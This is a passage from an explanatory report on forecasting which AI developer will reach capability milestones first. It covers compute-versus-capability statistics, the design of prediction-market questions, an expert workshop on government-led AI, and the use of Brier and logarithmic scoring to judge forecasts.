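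They also left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the training figures do not include the compute used for that work. When those models are included, progress at the frontier depends less on scale, though scale remains the main driver. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini, for example, scores 2.16 on a general index from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5.

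The study's estimates of developer effects are least certain for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the developers that matter most for predicting the leader. All three have few models in the sample, and none of their effects is statistically significant. OpenAI's estimate corresponds to using compute about ten times as efficiently as a small developer, but given the standard error, the true figure could be anywhere from a fifth to about 550 times. We therefore can't tell from the study which of the three has the best secret methods.

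Secret methods would matter more for a milestone based on cost or size than for one based on the highest score. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold over the period, with secret methods and shared progress contributing about equally. The developer most likely to be first to put a capable model on a phone could therefore differ from the one most likely to reach the highest score.

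### Why compute can explain progress but not the leader

A 5,000-fold increase in compute outweighs a 60-fold difference in efficiency, but no leading developer uses 5,000 times as much compute as another. In December 2025, the largest of the five used 2.8 times as much as the smallest. A general rise in compute can therefore explain nearly all the progress of the best models while barely affecting which company makes the best one.

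Doubling a model's compute adds 0.24 to the log-odds of its score, so if one model scores 80%, an otherwise identical one with twice the compute should score about 83%. Individual models vary by much more than that. At the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th percentile, even after Mertens and colleagues accounted for the developer and release period.

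An illustrative calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose efficiency is log-normal with that 41-fold spread, and two equally skilled developers each train one model. The logarithm of efficiency then has a standard deviation of ln(41)/2.563, or 1.45, where 2.563 is the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles in standard deviations. The difference between two models has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 2.05. If one developer has r times the compute,

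Chance that its model is better = Φ(ln(r) / 2.05)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. Twice the compute gives a 63% chance of having the better model, and ten times gives 87%. The table adds a wider spread, which Mertens and colleagues found on a mathematics test, and a much narrower hypothetical one.

| Advantage in training compute | 186-fold spread (mathematics test) | 41-fold spread (MMLU-Pro) | 5-fold spread (hypothetical) |
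|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 51% | 52% | 54% |
| 1.5 times | 56% | 58% | 68% |
| 2 times | 59% | 63% | 78% |
| 2.8 times | 64% | 69% | 88% |
| 10 times | 79% | 87% | over 99% |

The first, second and fourth rows match OpenAI's advantage over DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI in December 2025. They apply to those companies only if each put the same share of its compute into its best model, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

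In Tullock's formula, these chances correspond to a λ of about 0.6, 0.8 and 1.8 for a twofold advantage, from the widest spread to the narrowest. Because we don't know the true spread, we can't tell whether λ is above or below 1, and we couldn't tell from the patent data either. This λ also describes who has the better model at one time, and a small advantage in quality may not be enough to reach a milestone first.

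The spread among frontier models is probably narrower than 41-fold. The sample includes small and specialised models never meant to compete for the top score on a general test, and errors in the compute estimates show up as differences in efficiency. A developer's position depends on its best model rather than a typical one, and the best of several attempts varies less than a single attempt. If each side trained five models and we compared only the best, the developer with twice the compute on every model would lead about 70% of the time instead of 63%.

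Leading developers might still differ more than this suggests. They differ partly in how they train models to reason and use tools, and the study covers little of that work.

### The order of developers in 2025 and 2026

Ho and colleagues combined 38 tests into a single capability scale, and the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year on it. The table compares scores on this scale with each developer's rank by compute.

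| Developer | Rank by compute used, December 2025 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | GPT-5 | 2.65 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | Gemini | within about 0.2 of the top |
| Anthropic | 3 | Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 |
| Meta | 4 | Llama 4 | well behind the others |
| xAI | 5 | Grok 4 | 2.51 |

OpenAI ranked first in both compute and capability. If the two were unrelated, the same developer would still lead in both one time in five, so this is weak evidence of a link by itself.

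xAI is the clearest mismatch between compute and performance. It used about a third as much compute as OpenAI, yet Grok 4 was only 0.14 units behind GPT-5, or about three months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. Grok 4 also scored well above Claude Opus 4, although Anthropic had nearly twice xAI's compute at the end of the year.

Meta, by contrast, has done worse than its investment would suggest. It released Llama 4 in April 2025 to widespread disappointment, and by February 2026 its best model was more than a year and a half behind the frontier trend, partly because it had released nothing better since. Based on the chips it owned, Meta should have been ahead of OpenAI. The right measure is the compute its AI laboratory used, which would have put it fourth, and this explains much of the shortfall but not all of it. Epoch AI's estimate for Meta also dates from December, after the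 company had moved more resources into frontier AI, so it was probably devoting less to that work when it trained Llama 4.

Anthropic's position in 2025 depends on the task. Claude Opus 4's general score was 0.39 units below GPT-5's, equivalent to more than eight months of progress. But Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a programming test than their general scores predicted, and worse on a test that involved images. Anthropic may have concentrated on programming, which would let it achieve more there with a smaller budget. To predict who will reach a programming milestone first, forecasters should therefore give less weight to total compute and more to what each developer is trying to build.

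By May 2026, Epoch AI judged that DeepMind was behind the "top two", OpenAI and Anthropic, at agentic programming tasks. DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, so the ranking on these tasks did not match compute either.

On the 2025 scores, the developer with more compute was ahead in seven of the ten possible pairs among the five developers and behind in two. The remaining pair, DeepMind and xAI, was too close to rank. Under the illustrative formula, we would expect the developer with more compute to be ahead in six pairs if the spread is 41-fold and in seven if it is fivefold, compared with five by chance alone. The result is consistent with all three numbers, especially since four of the seven matches come from OpenAI being first in both compute and score.

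Developers without large compute budgets are unlikely to lead, but budgets barely help predict which of the leading few will be first. OpenAI's research compute cost about $8 billion in 2025, if half of its spending went to research. That is more than fifty times MiniMax's figure for a roughly similar period. Even with the 41-fold spread, the formula gives a developer with fifty times the compute a 97% chance of having the better model, and MiniMax has stayed behind the frontier.

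### Does compute bring success, or success bring compute?

The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI (2026). Better models bring in customers and investors, whose money buys more compute.

Anthropic is a partial example of this. It was already near the front in May 2026, with models it had developed while spending much less than OpenAI. Its annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, and had reportedly approached $45 billion by May. Its spending on compute was reportedly about $3 billion in the first quarter, with $6 billion expected in the second, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third. Someone who compared spending and capability only in the autumn might wrongly conclude that Anthropic's large budget had put it near the front.

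Even a developer's compute use is partly a result of its success. OpenAI used about half of its computing capacity in 2025 to answer users' requests. If a rival's model became more popular, the rival would need more chips to run it, and its total compute use would rise even if it did no extra research. Research compute is a better measure of effort, but outsiders can estimate it for only a few companies.

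Failure can also increase spending. In late 2025, after Llama 4, Meta offered researchers enormous pay packages and promised its new laboratory industry-leading levels of compute. A comparison that uses spending after a disappointing model will make investment look less effective than it is. Anthropic's experience biases the comparison in the opposite direction, and we don't know which effect is larger across the industry.

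One partial remedy is to compare each model with what its developer spent in the year or so before its release. This avoids counting spending funded by a model's revenue as a cause of that model. For the leading models of May 2026, the relevant figures are from 2025, when Anthropic spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI. Earlier successes still affect the comparison, because they helped to pay for the 2025 budgets.

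### Comparing countries

Spending differs much more between countries than between American developers. *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (The Next Web, 2026) reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. It puts the performance gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023.

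The investment ratio overstates the American advantage in resources for building frontier models. It leaves out government money, and much of the private investment it counts goes to companies that don't build these models. Estimates of the American advantage in compute are smaller. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts it at roughly seven to one and estimates that the US leads by six to nine months.

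A national total also matters less if many companies share it. Parrack considers the possibility that China pools its compute and the United States can't. If five American developers split their country's compute equally and one Chinese project got all of China's, each American developer would have only 1.4 to 1.8 times as much as the Chinese project. America would still be more likely to win, because it would have five attempts to China's one. But it would have fewer than five independent chances if its developers hired from each other and used similar methods.

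### The figures that nobody outside has

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) tried to forecast AI milestones from public data but ended up auditing the data. He selected 62 AI systems, recorded what was known about each by 12 August 2026, and looked for those with both an estimate of training compute and a time horizon. The evaluation organisation METR defines a system's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes with a 50% success rate.

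Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon. The 35 open-weight models all had compute estimates but no time horizon. Of the 27 closed models, 26 had a time horizon, but 19 lacked a compute estimate, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Costa describes the sample as an audit rather than a complete list, so other systems may have both figures. But the gap affects the models that a forecaster of the current race most wants to compare.

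Whether a model's compute is publicly known depends on the developer, the date and whether anyone can download the model, so the figures are not missing at random. We can't assume that the relationship in the seven complete records also holds for the other closed models.

Revising a test can also change the apparent gap between two developers. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both versions of its time-horizon test. On average, if one system's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times the other's on the new one. With only seven systems, the true figure could be between 2.0 and 2.6. This would not change who is ahead, but it could make a lead appear to grow when only the test had changed.

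The relationship between compute and capability is much more regular within a single developer than across developers. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) found that OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons both grew at steady exponential rates from 2018 to 2025. They also examined two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each made up of models that differ in size but use nearly the same methods. Within each family, the logarithm of the time horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. After allowing for each family's level on each test, a single common slope accounted for 91% of the remaining variation.

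The fit is good because almost nothing except compute varies within a family, whereas rivals also differ in their methods, data and goals. The finding is therefore more useful for predicting dates than for predicting which developer leads. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of time horizons. Under this model, if OpenAI's compute grows as slowly as the company expected in 2025, its systems will reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. The model assumes that progress in methods depends on compute for experiments, so it rules out a rapid acceleration driven by AI researchers alone.

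Publishing the training compute of every developer's best model would help show how much compute matters among the leaders, but the answer would not come quickly. It would take about 75 independent comparisons to tell reliably whether a twofold compute advantage gives a 63% or a 78% chance of being ahead. Five leading developers provide only ten pairs at any one time, and those pairs are not independent because they share developers.

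## How do forecasters estimate who will be first?

In November 2025, forecasters on the public forecasting website Metaculus gave Google's parent company, Alphabet, a 35% chance and OpenAI a 21% chance in *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025). That same month, traders in Manifold's play-money market *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* gave OpenAI 29% and Google 24%. Some of this disagreement may be about the companies, but the two questions also have different rules, so even people with the same views could have answered them differently.

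### Writing the question

A milestone that sounds clear can still be hard to test. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" by early 2027, meaning AI that matches the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes this prediction more specific and then explains why it is probably wrong.

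Under the more detailed test in Manifold's market, an AI system counts as human-level if it can match human professionals in at least 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. But a widespread consensus among AI researchers overrides this test. If researchers declared one company's system to be AGI a few months before another company's passed the jobs test, the first company would win.

A simpler method is to wait for somebody to claim success. *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* (RyanBeck, 2024) used this method, and Metaculus later resolved the question as no. Claims are easy to observe, but a company that wants publicity can make one early. A test score avoids this problem. Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* uses the public leaderboard of a reasoning test, but in April 2026 the question's creator had not decided whether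 a model would count if it needed extra software that another company had built around it.

The list of contenders must include every possible winner exactly once. In Metaculus's *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023), forecasters gave for-profit companies 76%, governments 15%, and all other groups a combined 15%. These add up to 106%, so they can't all be probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes. Dividing each by 1.06 brings the total to 100% and gives for-profit companies 72%, but it remains unclear which category a company working under a government contract belongs to.

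Mergers cause a similar problem. Under Manifold's rules, if Meta bought Anthropic and Anthropic's researchers still led the work, Anthropic would win even if Meta paid for everything. If no partner clearly led, the win would go to whichever came first on the list. For Manifold's *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?*, the author instead planned to split the result between two contenders that merged.

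The list also needs an "other" option. In Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize*, forecasters gave OpenAI 29%, Google 17% and "another organization" 28%. The winner was not named on the list, so without that option forecasters would have had to divide that 28% among companies that all lost.

Careless wording can make a question useless for predicting the winner. Manifold's *Will China or the US announce 'AGI' first?* resolves as yes if either country announces AGI by the end of 2030. Traders gave this a 60% chance, but we can't infer from this which country they expected to be first.

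### Which date counts?

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture in computer science about a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether a list of simple logical conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Both companies' models found a faster method.

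OpenAI was first if priority goes to whoever publishes first. It announced the result on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic released its paper later, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists.

If the winner is whoever discovered the result first, the answer is less clear. Anthropic dates its model's core algorithm to 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement. The file name of OpenAI's manuscript contains the date 25 October, which shows that OpenAI had the result by then, but its model could have found the main idea before or after the 16th. Самойлова (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, an article for the Russian science magazine N + 1, reports that the two models reached the result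 independently.

Another option is to wait until outside experts have checked the proof. OpenAI published a computer-checked version with its announcement and arranged for three specialists to verify and study the proof. On 28 October, Computational Complexity called the hypothesis "toast", though its writer had not checked the proof himself. The date could therefore depend on whether the rule requires a computer check, a specialist's approval or a general consensus.

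A month earlier, another mathematical result led to a dispute over credit. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about his unpublished work on the equations of fluid flow and then focused on an often-ignored version of the same prize problem. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI denies having seen the work. To forecast who would solve this problem first, we would need to know whether every version counted and whether a contender could win by building on a rival's unpublished idea.

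The gap between discovery and announcement could be much longer for AGI. Forecasters on Metaculus estimated how long the first AGI would be online before becoming public, as judged by historians 50 years later. Their median was 1,334 hours, or about eight weeks, with a range from 11 days to almost eight months. Suppose laboratory A reaches the milestone 30 days before laboratory B, and each announces it after a random delay that averages eight weeks. If the delays are independent and memoryless, B has a 29% chance of announcing first.

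The best rule for what counts as being first depends on why we want the forecast. Someone predicting which company will attract customers may care most about the public release. A government worried about a rival's secret weapon would care about when the rival first had a working system.

### A workshop on government-led AI

The forecasters can get a starting probability from a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the present one, and then adjust it for what is different this time. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a 2025 workshop that shows how this works and how much judgement it involves.

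The milestone was an AI system that makes leading researchers ten times as fast at improving AI methods. In principle, a forecaster could test whether a system meets this standard by randomly assigning some teams to work for ten weeks without modern AI and others to work for one week with the new system. Judges would then compare the results without knowing which team produced them. If nobody ran the experiment, a panel of experts would decide whether the system qualified.

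The participants estimated the probability that a project led by the US government would build the first such system, assuming that it would first be developed in the United States by the end of 2035. The government would count as the leader only if it decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model. Buying a system a company had already built would not count, nor would having the power to stop a company's training run.

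The organisers listed 82 possible participants and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy, with experience at places such as the Department of Defense and the CIA. They met online for three hours and followed the IDEA protocol, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each participant first made a private forecast and gave reasons for it. They then saw everyone else's forecasts under pseudonyms, looked at historical data and discussed their disagreements. Finally, each made a new forecast, and the organisers averaged the new forecasts. Unlike some similar methods, IDEA does not require a consensus.

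The historical data covered 35 American innovations, which the organisers had sorted into five reference classes.

| Reference class | Share led by the US government |
|---|---|
| Past AI developments | 23% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
| Megaprojects, costing over 0.1% of US GDP | 78% |

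Advanced AI could belong to all five classes, so the starting probability could be anywhere from 23% to 78%. The organisers also provided a statistical tool that combined them. It gave 59% with equal weights, but the 90% interval ran from 21% to 88%.

The participants' final estimates averaged 34%, well below the tool's estimate. They thought a government-led consortium of laboratories was the most likely form, at 14%, followed by a contract with a single company, at 9%. They gave 4% each to a government laboratory and nationalisation, and 3% to forcing a company to do the work.

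Three participants argued that competition with China would make a government project more likely. But four expected the government to prefer a supporting role, and four thought AI might advance too quickly for the government to organise a project in time. Three expected the government to acquire a system only after a company had built one.

The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. Because the organisers gave every estimate equal weight, the result depended partly on who accepted the invitation. If ten experts and one forecaster had attended and each group's average had stayed the same, the combined figure would have been 39%.

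The average 90% interval around participants' probability estimates was 11–61%. The organisers had asked them to imagine a perfectly rational forecaster with all the information anyone could gather, and to give a range that would probably include that forecaster's answer. The wide interval suggests that participants thought better information could change their forecasts a lot.

Participants did not get that information from three hours of discussion and data. Eight of the 11 said the historical data had led them to raise their forecasts, but most changes were small. The average interval widened slightly, from 48.9 to 50.1 percentage points. Participants' first forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in their final ones (an R² of 0.9), so people who started high mostly finished high. That statistic alone doesn't prove that they barely changed their forecasts, since it would be even higher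 if everyone had raised theirs by exactly ten points.

The 34% applies only if somebody first develops such a system in the United States by 2035. To get the overall chance that a US government project is first by then, we multiply 34% by the probability of that condition. If that probability is 60%, the overall chance is about 20%.

Other forecasts give governments a lower chance of being first. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave an 11% chance that the group responsible for the first AGI would be part of a government project. Their median date for the launch of an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo was February 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because a government could start a huge project and still lose to a company. The workshop's participants were more confident in the government, and the difference in milestones doesn't obviously explain why. Their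 milestone may come earlier than AGI, which would give the government less time to act.

### Forecasts of the first AGI developer

Metaculus opened its question about individual developers on 7 August 2025. The table shows how the forecasts had changed by the following June.

| Date | Forecasters | Alphabet | OpenAI | Anthropic | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | 58 | 32.7% | 23.2% | 18.0% | 26.1% |
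| 21 November 2025 | 61 | 35.2% | 21.5% | 17.7% | 25.6% |
| June 2026 | 78 | 33.1% | 21.6% | 26.4% | 18.9% |

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the forecast, gaining mostly from the smaller contenders, while Alphabet stayed in front. New participants probably don't explain the whole change. If the figures were simple averages and the 61 forecasters from November had kept their views, the 17 newcomers would have had to give Anthropic an average of 58%. More likely, some forecasters changed their minds after seeing Anthropic's progress in early 2026.

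By October 2026, 98 people had forecast the winner, compared with the 1,900 who had answered Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, which had a median forecast of April 2030 in December. A few people changing their minds can therefore affect the forecast of the winner much more than the forecast of the date.

Manifold's traders, by contrast, lowered their estimate of OpenAI's chances from 31% to 29% between about April and November 2025, while raising Google's from 20% to 24% and lowering Anthropic's from 16% to 12%. Only 60 people had traded by November. The Information has reported that two Manifold markets had Google DeepMind as the favourite, so the site's users did not consistently prefer OpenAI.

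The market's deadline makes its prices harder to interpret. Metaculus' question can stay open until the end of 2075. Manifold's closes at the end of 2029, and if nobody has built AGI by then, the contender that has made the most progress wins. Suppose traders think there is a 40% chance of AGI by the deadline. If OpenAI has a 20% chance of winning in that case and a 35% chance of being judged the leader otherwise, its price should be

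0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 35% = 29%

A price of 29% could therefore mean that traders give OpenAI only a one-in-five chance of winning if the race ends by 2030. Manifold's market also counts the first contender to reveal AGI publicly as the winner, which could favour a company that releases its systems quickly.

We can compare both sets of forecasts with one based only on computing power. The next table uses Epoch AI's estimates of the compute each developer was using in December 2025 and assumes a returns exponent of 1. It shows each company's chance of winning if one of these three wins, so we don't have to guess the chance that another developer wins.

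| Forecast | OpenAI | Alphabet | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used, December 2025 | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| Manifold, November 2025 | 45% | 37% | 18% |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | 29% | 47% | 24% |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | 27% | 41% | 33% |

Manifold's traders were closer to the compute forecast than Metaculus' forecasters were. That could be a coincidence, especially given the market's deadline rule. A lower returns exponent doesn't bring the compute forecast closer to Metaculus. With an exponent of 0.5, the compute forecast is 36% for OpenAI, 34% for Alphabet and 30% for Anthropic, so OpenAI is still the favourite.

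The Metaculus forecasters may have been counting resources Alphabet could use later. If we replace DeepMind's compute with all the chips Google owned, Alphabet's share rises from 35% to 63%. The forecasters' 47% for November is between those figures. They may also have been thinking of Google's profits, its researchers or its record, and we can't tell which from the forecast alone.

The June forecast puts Anthropic's chance of being first at 33%, above its 26% share of compute. Moving from 26% to 33% raises its odds by about 40%. That would be reasonable if the other evidence, such as the quality of its models, were 40% more likely to appear when Anthropic goes on to win than when it loses. Compute used in December is also an imperfect starting point for a race that may not end until 2030.

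Several people's forecasts are easy to combine when they cover the same options, but the result depends on the method. Suppose three forecasters give A, B and C the following chances of being first.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Second forecaster | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Third forecaster | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Mean | 43% | 30% | 27% |
| Median | 50% | 30% | 30% |

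The means add up to 100%, but the medians add up to 110% and need scaling down. Medians are less sensitive to one extreme forecast, which helps if that forecaster is careless but hurts if they alone know something important.

### What happens if A doubles its spending?

An investor may want to know A's chance of winning if it doubles its budget. Forecasters can give one probability that A wins assuming it doubles its spending and another assuming it doesn't, but the difference between the two usually won't equal the effect of the extra money.

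Suppose A spends $200 million a year and B spends $100 million. There is a 25% chance that A has made a private discovery that doubles the value of every dollar it spends. If A has made the discovery, there is an 80% chance it will double its budget; if it hasn't, the chance is 10%. With a returns exponent of 1, A's chance of winning is as follows.

| | A keeps its budget | A doubles its budget |
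|---|---|---|
| No private discovery | 67% | 80% |
| Private discovery | 80% | 89% |

If we learn that A has doubled its budget, the chance that it has made the discovery rises from 25% to 73%, and we should give it an 86% chance of winning. If we learn that A has kept its budget the same, we should give it a 68% chance.

If a donor instead gave A the extra money for reasons unrelated to its research, A's chance would rise from 70% to 82%. So the money itself causes only about 12 points of the increase. The other seven reflect what forecasters learn from A's decision.

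A rival that sees A double its budget should use the 86%, because it needs to know how strong A now is. A donor deciding whether to fund A should use the 12-point increase. Someone who wants the donor's answer should specify in the question where the money comes from, for example: "If a court awards A $200 million a year in an unrelated lawsuit, and A spends it all on the race, what is its chance of winning?"

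Bad news can also lead a contender to spend more, as when Meta increased its investment after a disappointing model. A forecaster who learns that such a contender has doubled its budget might barely raise their estimate of its chance of winning, even if the extra money helps.

In Metaculus' *If the first AGI is developed by a publicly traded company*, 47 forecasters gave a 75% chance that the winning company's shares would have strongly outperformed the global market in the months beforehand. To use this to predict the winner, we also need to know how often losing companies' shares do as well. For example, if a listed company has a 20% chance of winning, and 40% of losers would also have strongly outperformed, then seeing its shares do so raises its chance to 32%. This doesn't mean that investors could help it win by bidding up its shares.

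People can also overlook the condition. The workshop's organisers asked how likely the military or the intelligence agencies were to control the project if the US government led it. Several participants did not at first realise that they should assume government leadership, so their early answers were invalid. The final average was 46%. Multiplying this by the 34% chance of a government-led project gives a 16% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies control the winning project, again assuming that the system is first developed in the United States by 2035.

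### When a percentage is not a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future of AI, described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. It asked its panel to predict what share of panellists would later choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

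A critic objected that the two are different. An average of 23% could mean that everyone expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, so it would almost certainly lose the vote. It could also mean that there is a 23% chance the whole panel will choose it. One of the survey's own participants admitted misreading the question as asking for the chance that each scenario would get the most votes.

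The critic also pointed out that "best match" does not mean "accurate description". If progress fell well short of even the slow scenario, that scenario would still be the best match. An institute staff member accepted that its summary should have said "best matching" and promised to correct the report. A defender of the survey considered the error minor. He argued that the experts had given the slow scenario only 28%, so they didn't seem to think it was too ambitious. The critic replied that we can't tell from the answers how people would have responded to a better question.

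The same ambiguity could affect a forecast of who will be first. Suppose experts predict that 60% of a future panel will name A as the winner and 40% B. If they expect a clear result, A has a 60% chance of winning. If they expect a near tie to divide the panel, as could happen with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, A may be almost certain to win a majority.

Another method is to survey experts. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report a survey of foreign-policy experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Of those surveyed, 46% expected only a few actors to be able to develop frontier AI in 2035, while 54% expected this ability to spread to dozens of countries and other groups. Brandt and Segal think the first group expects progress to keep depending on expensive computing power, while the second expects cheaper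 methods.

These percentages don't measure how confident each expert was. If everyone in the first group was 90% sure and everyone in the second was only 60% sure, the average probability that frontier AI stays with a few actors would be 63%, even though most experts expected it to spread.

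## How are these forecasts scored, and how accurate have they been?

Good Judgment Open asked forecasters who would win the 2025 ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning for AI systems. The crowd gave OpenAI the highest probability, 29%, but "another organization" won. The forecast may still have been good, because a contender with a 29% chance should lose 71% of the time. To judge it, we need a score that accounts for all the probabilities, and something to compare that score with.

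### The Brier score

The best-known score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed comparing each probability with what happened, squaring the differences and adding them up:

Brier score = (p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecaster's probability that contender i would win, and oᵢ is 1 if i won and 0 if it lost. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who was certain that a losing contender would win scores 2. The calculation for the ARC Prize follows.

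| Option | Crowd's forecast | Result | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another organization | 28% | 1 | 0.518 |
| OpenAI | 29% | 0 | 0.084 |
| Google | 17% | 0 | 0.029 |
| Anthropic | 9% | 0 | 0.008 |
| xAI | 9% | 0 | 0.008 |
| DeepSeek | 6% | 0 | 0.004 |
| Meta | 3% | 0 | 0.001 |
| Total | 101%, because of rounding | 1 | 0.65 |

Giving all seven options the same chance would have scored 0.86, so the crowd did better than someone who knew nothing about the contenders. A forecast based only on computing power would have done much worse. Dividing all the probability among five American developers, in proportion to Epoch AI's estimates of the compute they used in December 2025, leaves none for anyone else and scores 1.22.

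The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks laboratory A has a two-thirds chance of beating laboratory B. Reporting 67% gives an expected score of 0.44, where lower is better, compared with 0.50 for reporting 50% and 0.67 for reporting 100%.

### The logarithmic score

Metaculus bases its scores on the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the correct answer, according to its *Scores FAQ*. A perfect forecast scores 0, and worse forecasts score lower. The ARC Prize crowd gave the correct answer a 28% chance, so it scores ln(0.28), or −1.27. A forecast that gave every option an equal chance would score −1.95. Metaculus also rescales these scores so that equal chances score 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100, which would give the crowd 35.

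The two rules can rank forecasts differently because the logarithmic score depends only on the winner's probability. If the crowd had kept 28% for "another organization" and put the other 72% on OpenAI, its logarithmic score would have been the same, but its Brier score would have risen from 0.65 to 1.04.

The scoring rules also differ in how heavily they penalize forecasters who are nearly certain and wrong. On the logarithmic scale, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if right and loses 2.3 if wrong. Giving the eventual winner no chance scores minus infinity, so the average for the forecast based on compute shares would stay at minus infinity however well it did in later contests. This makes the logarithmic score a strict test of whether a forecaster has given some probability to a contender nobody has noticed.

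### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. Brier checked this for 85 rain forecasts. When the forecast chance of rain was below 20%, it rained 7% of the time, which is about right. When the forecast was 80% or more, it rained only half the time, so those forecasts were much too high.

A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. If five laboratories each win a fifth of a long series of races, a forecaster who always gives each of them 20% is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about who will win the next one. That forecaster's Brier score would be 0.80 every time. Someone who could tell which laboratories were more likely to win a given race would get a lower, and so better, score on average.

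Testing calibration also takes many resolved questions. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) draws on tens of thousands of prediction markets from Kalshi and Polymarket. Manifold advertises that its forecasts are within 4 percentage points of the true probability on average, but that figure covers questions of every kind. Its traders could be well calibrated on elections and still overrate the favourites in AI races.

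### Why one contest says little

The ARC Prize shows how hard it can be to learn from a single result. According to Nvidia, two of its researchers won with a small model of 4 billion parameters. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the contest's technical report, lists their score as 24%, at a computing cost of 20 cents per task. This could count as a win for the richer side, because Nvidia is one of the world's most valuable companies, or as a win for a cheap method, because the model was small.

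The organisers also tested commercial systems outside the contest. ARC Prize (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task, and that a system Poetiq built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at about $30 per task. A question about the highest score at any price would therefore have had a different answer. The prize for the top score in the contest was $25,000, which gave large laboratories little financial reason to enter.

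Even a clear result from one race would be weak evidence of which forecaster is better. Suppose A outspends B by two to one in a series of unrelated races and has a true two-thirds chance of winning each. One forecaster gives A 67% every time and another gives it 50%. The first scores 0.22 when A wins and 0.89 when it loses, while the second always scores 0.50 (lower is better). The worse forecaster has a 33% chance of having the better score after one race and a 21% chance after ten. It takes about 130 races for the better forecaster's expected advantage to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for treating a difference as more than luck.

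A fair test of forecasts based on resources needs many races, chosen before their results were known. The tester should also set the returns exponent and record each contender's spending before the race ends, because winning can bring in more money, as it did for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine.

Competing forecasts must also date from the same time, since a later one can use more news. According to Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the site handles this by scoring each forecaster for every day on which they have a forecast, then comparing their average score with the crowd's median score on the same days. The 0.65 for the ARC Prize covers only the crowd's final forecast, so it doesn't measure how well the crowd did over the whole time the question was open.

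Finally, the test needs to compare these forecasts with simple baselines. A forecast that gives every competitor an equal chance is usually easy to beat, but one that predicts the current leader will stay ahead can be much harder, and it doesn't require any budget data.

### Monthly bets on the leading model

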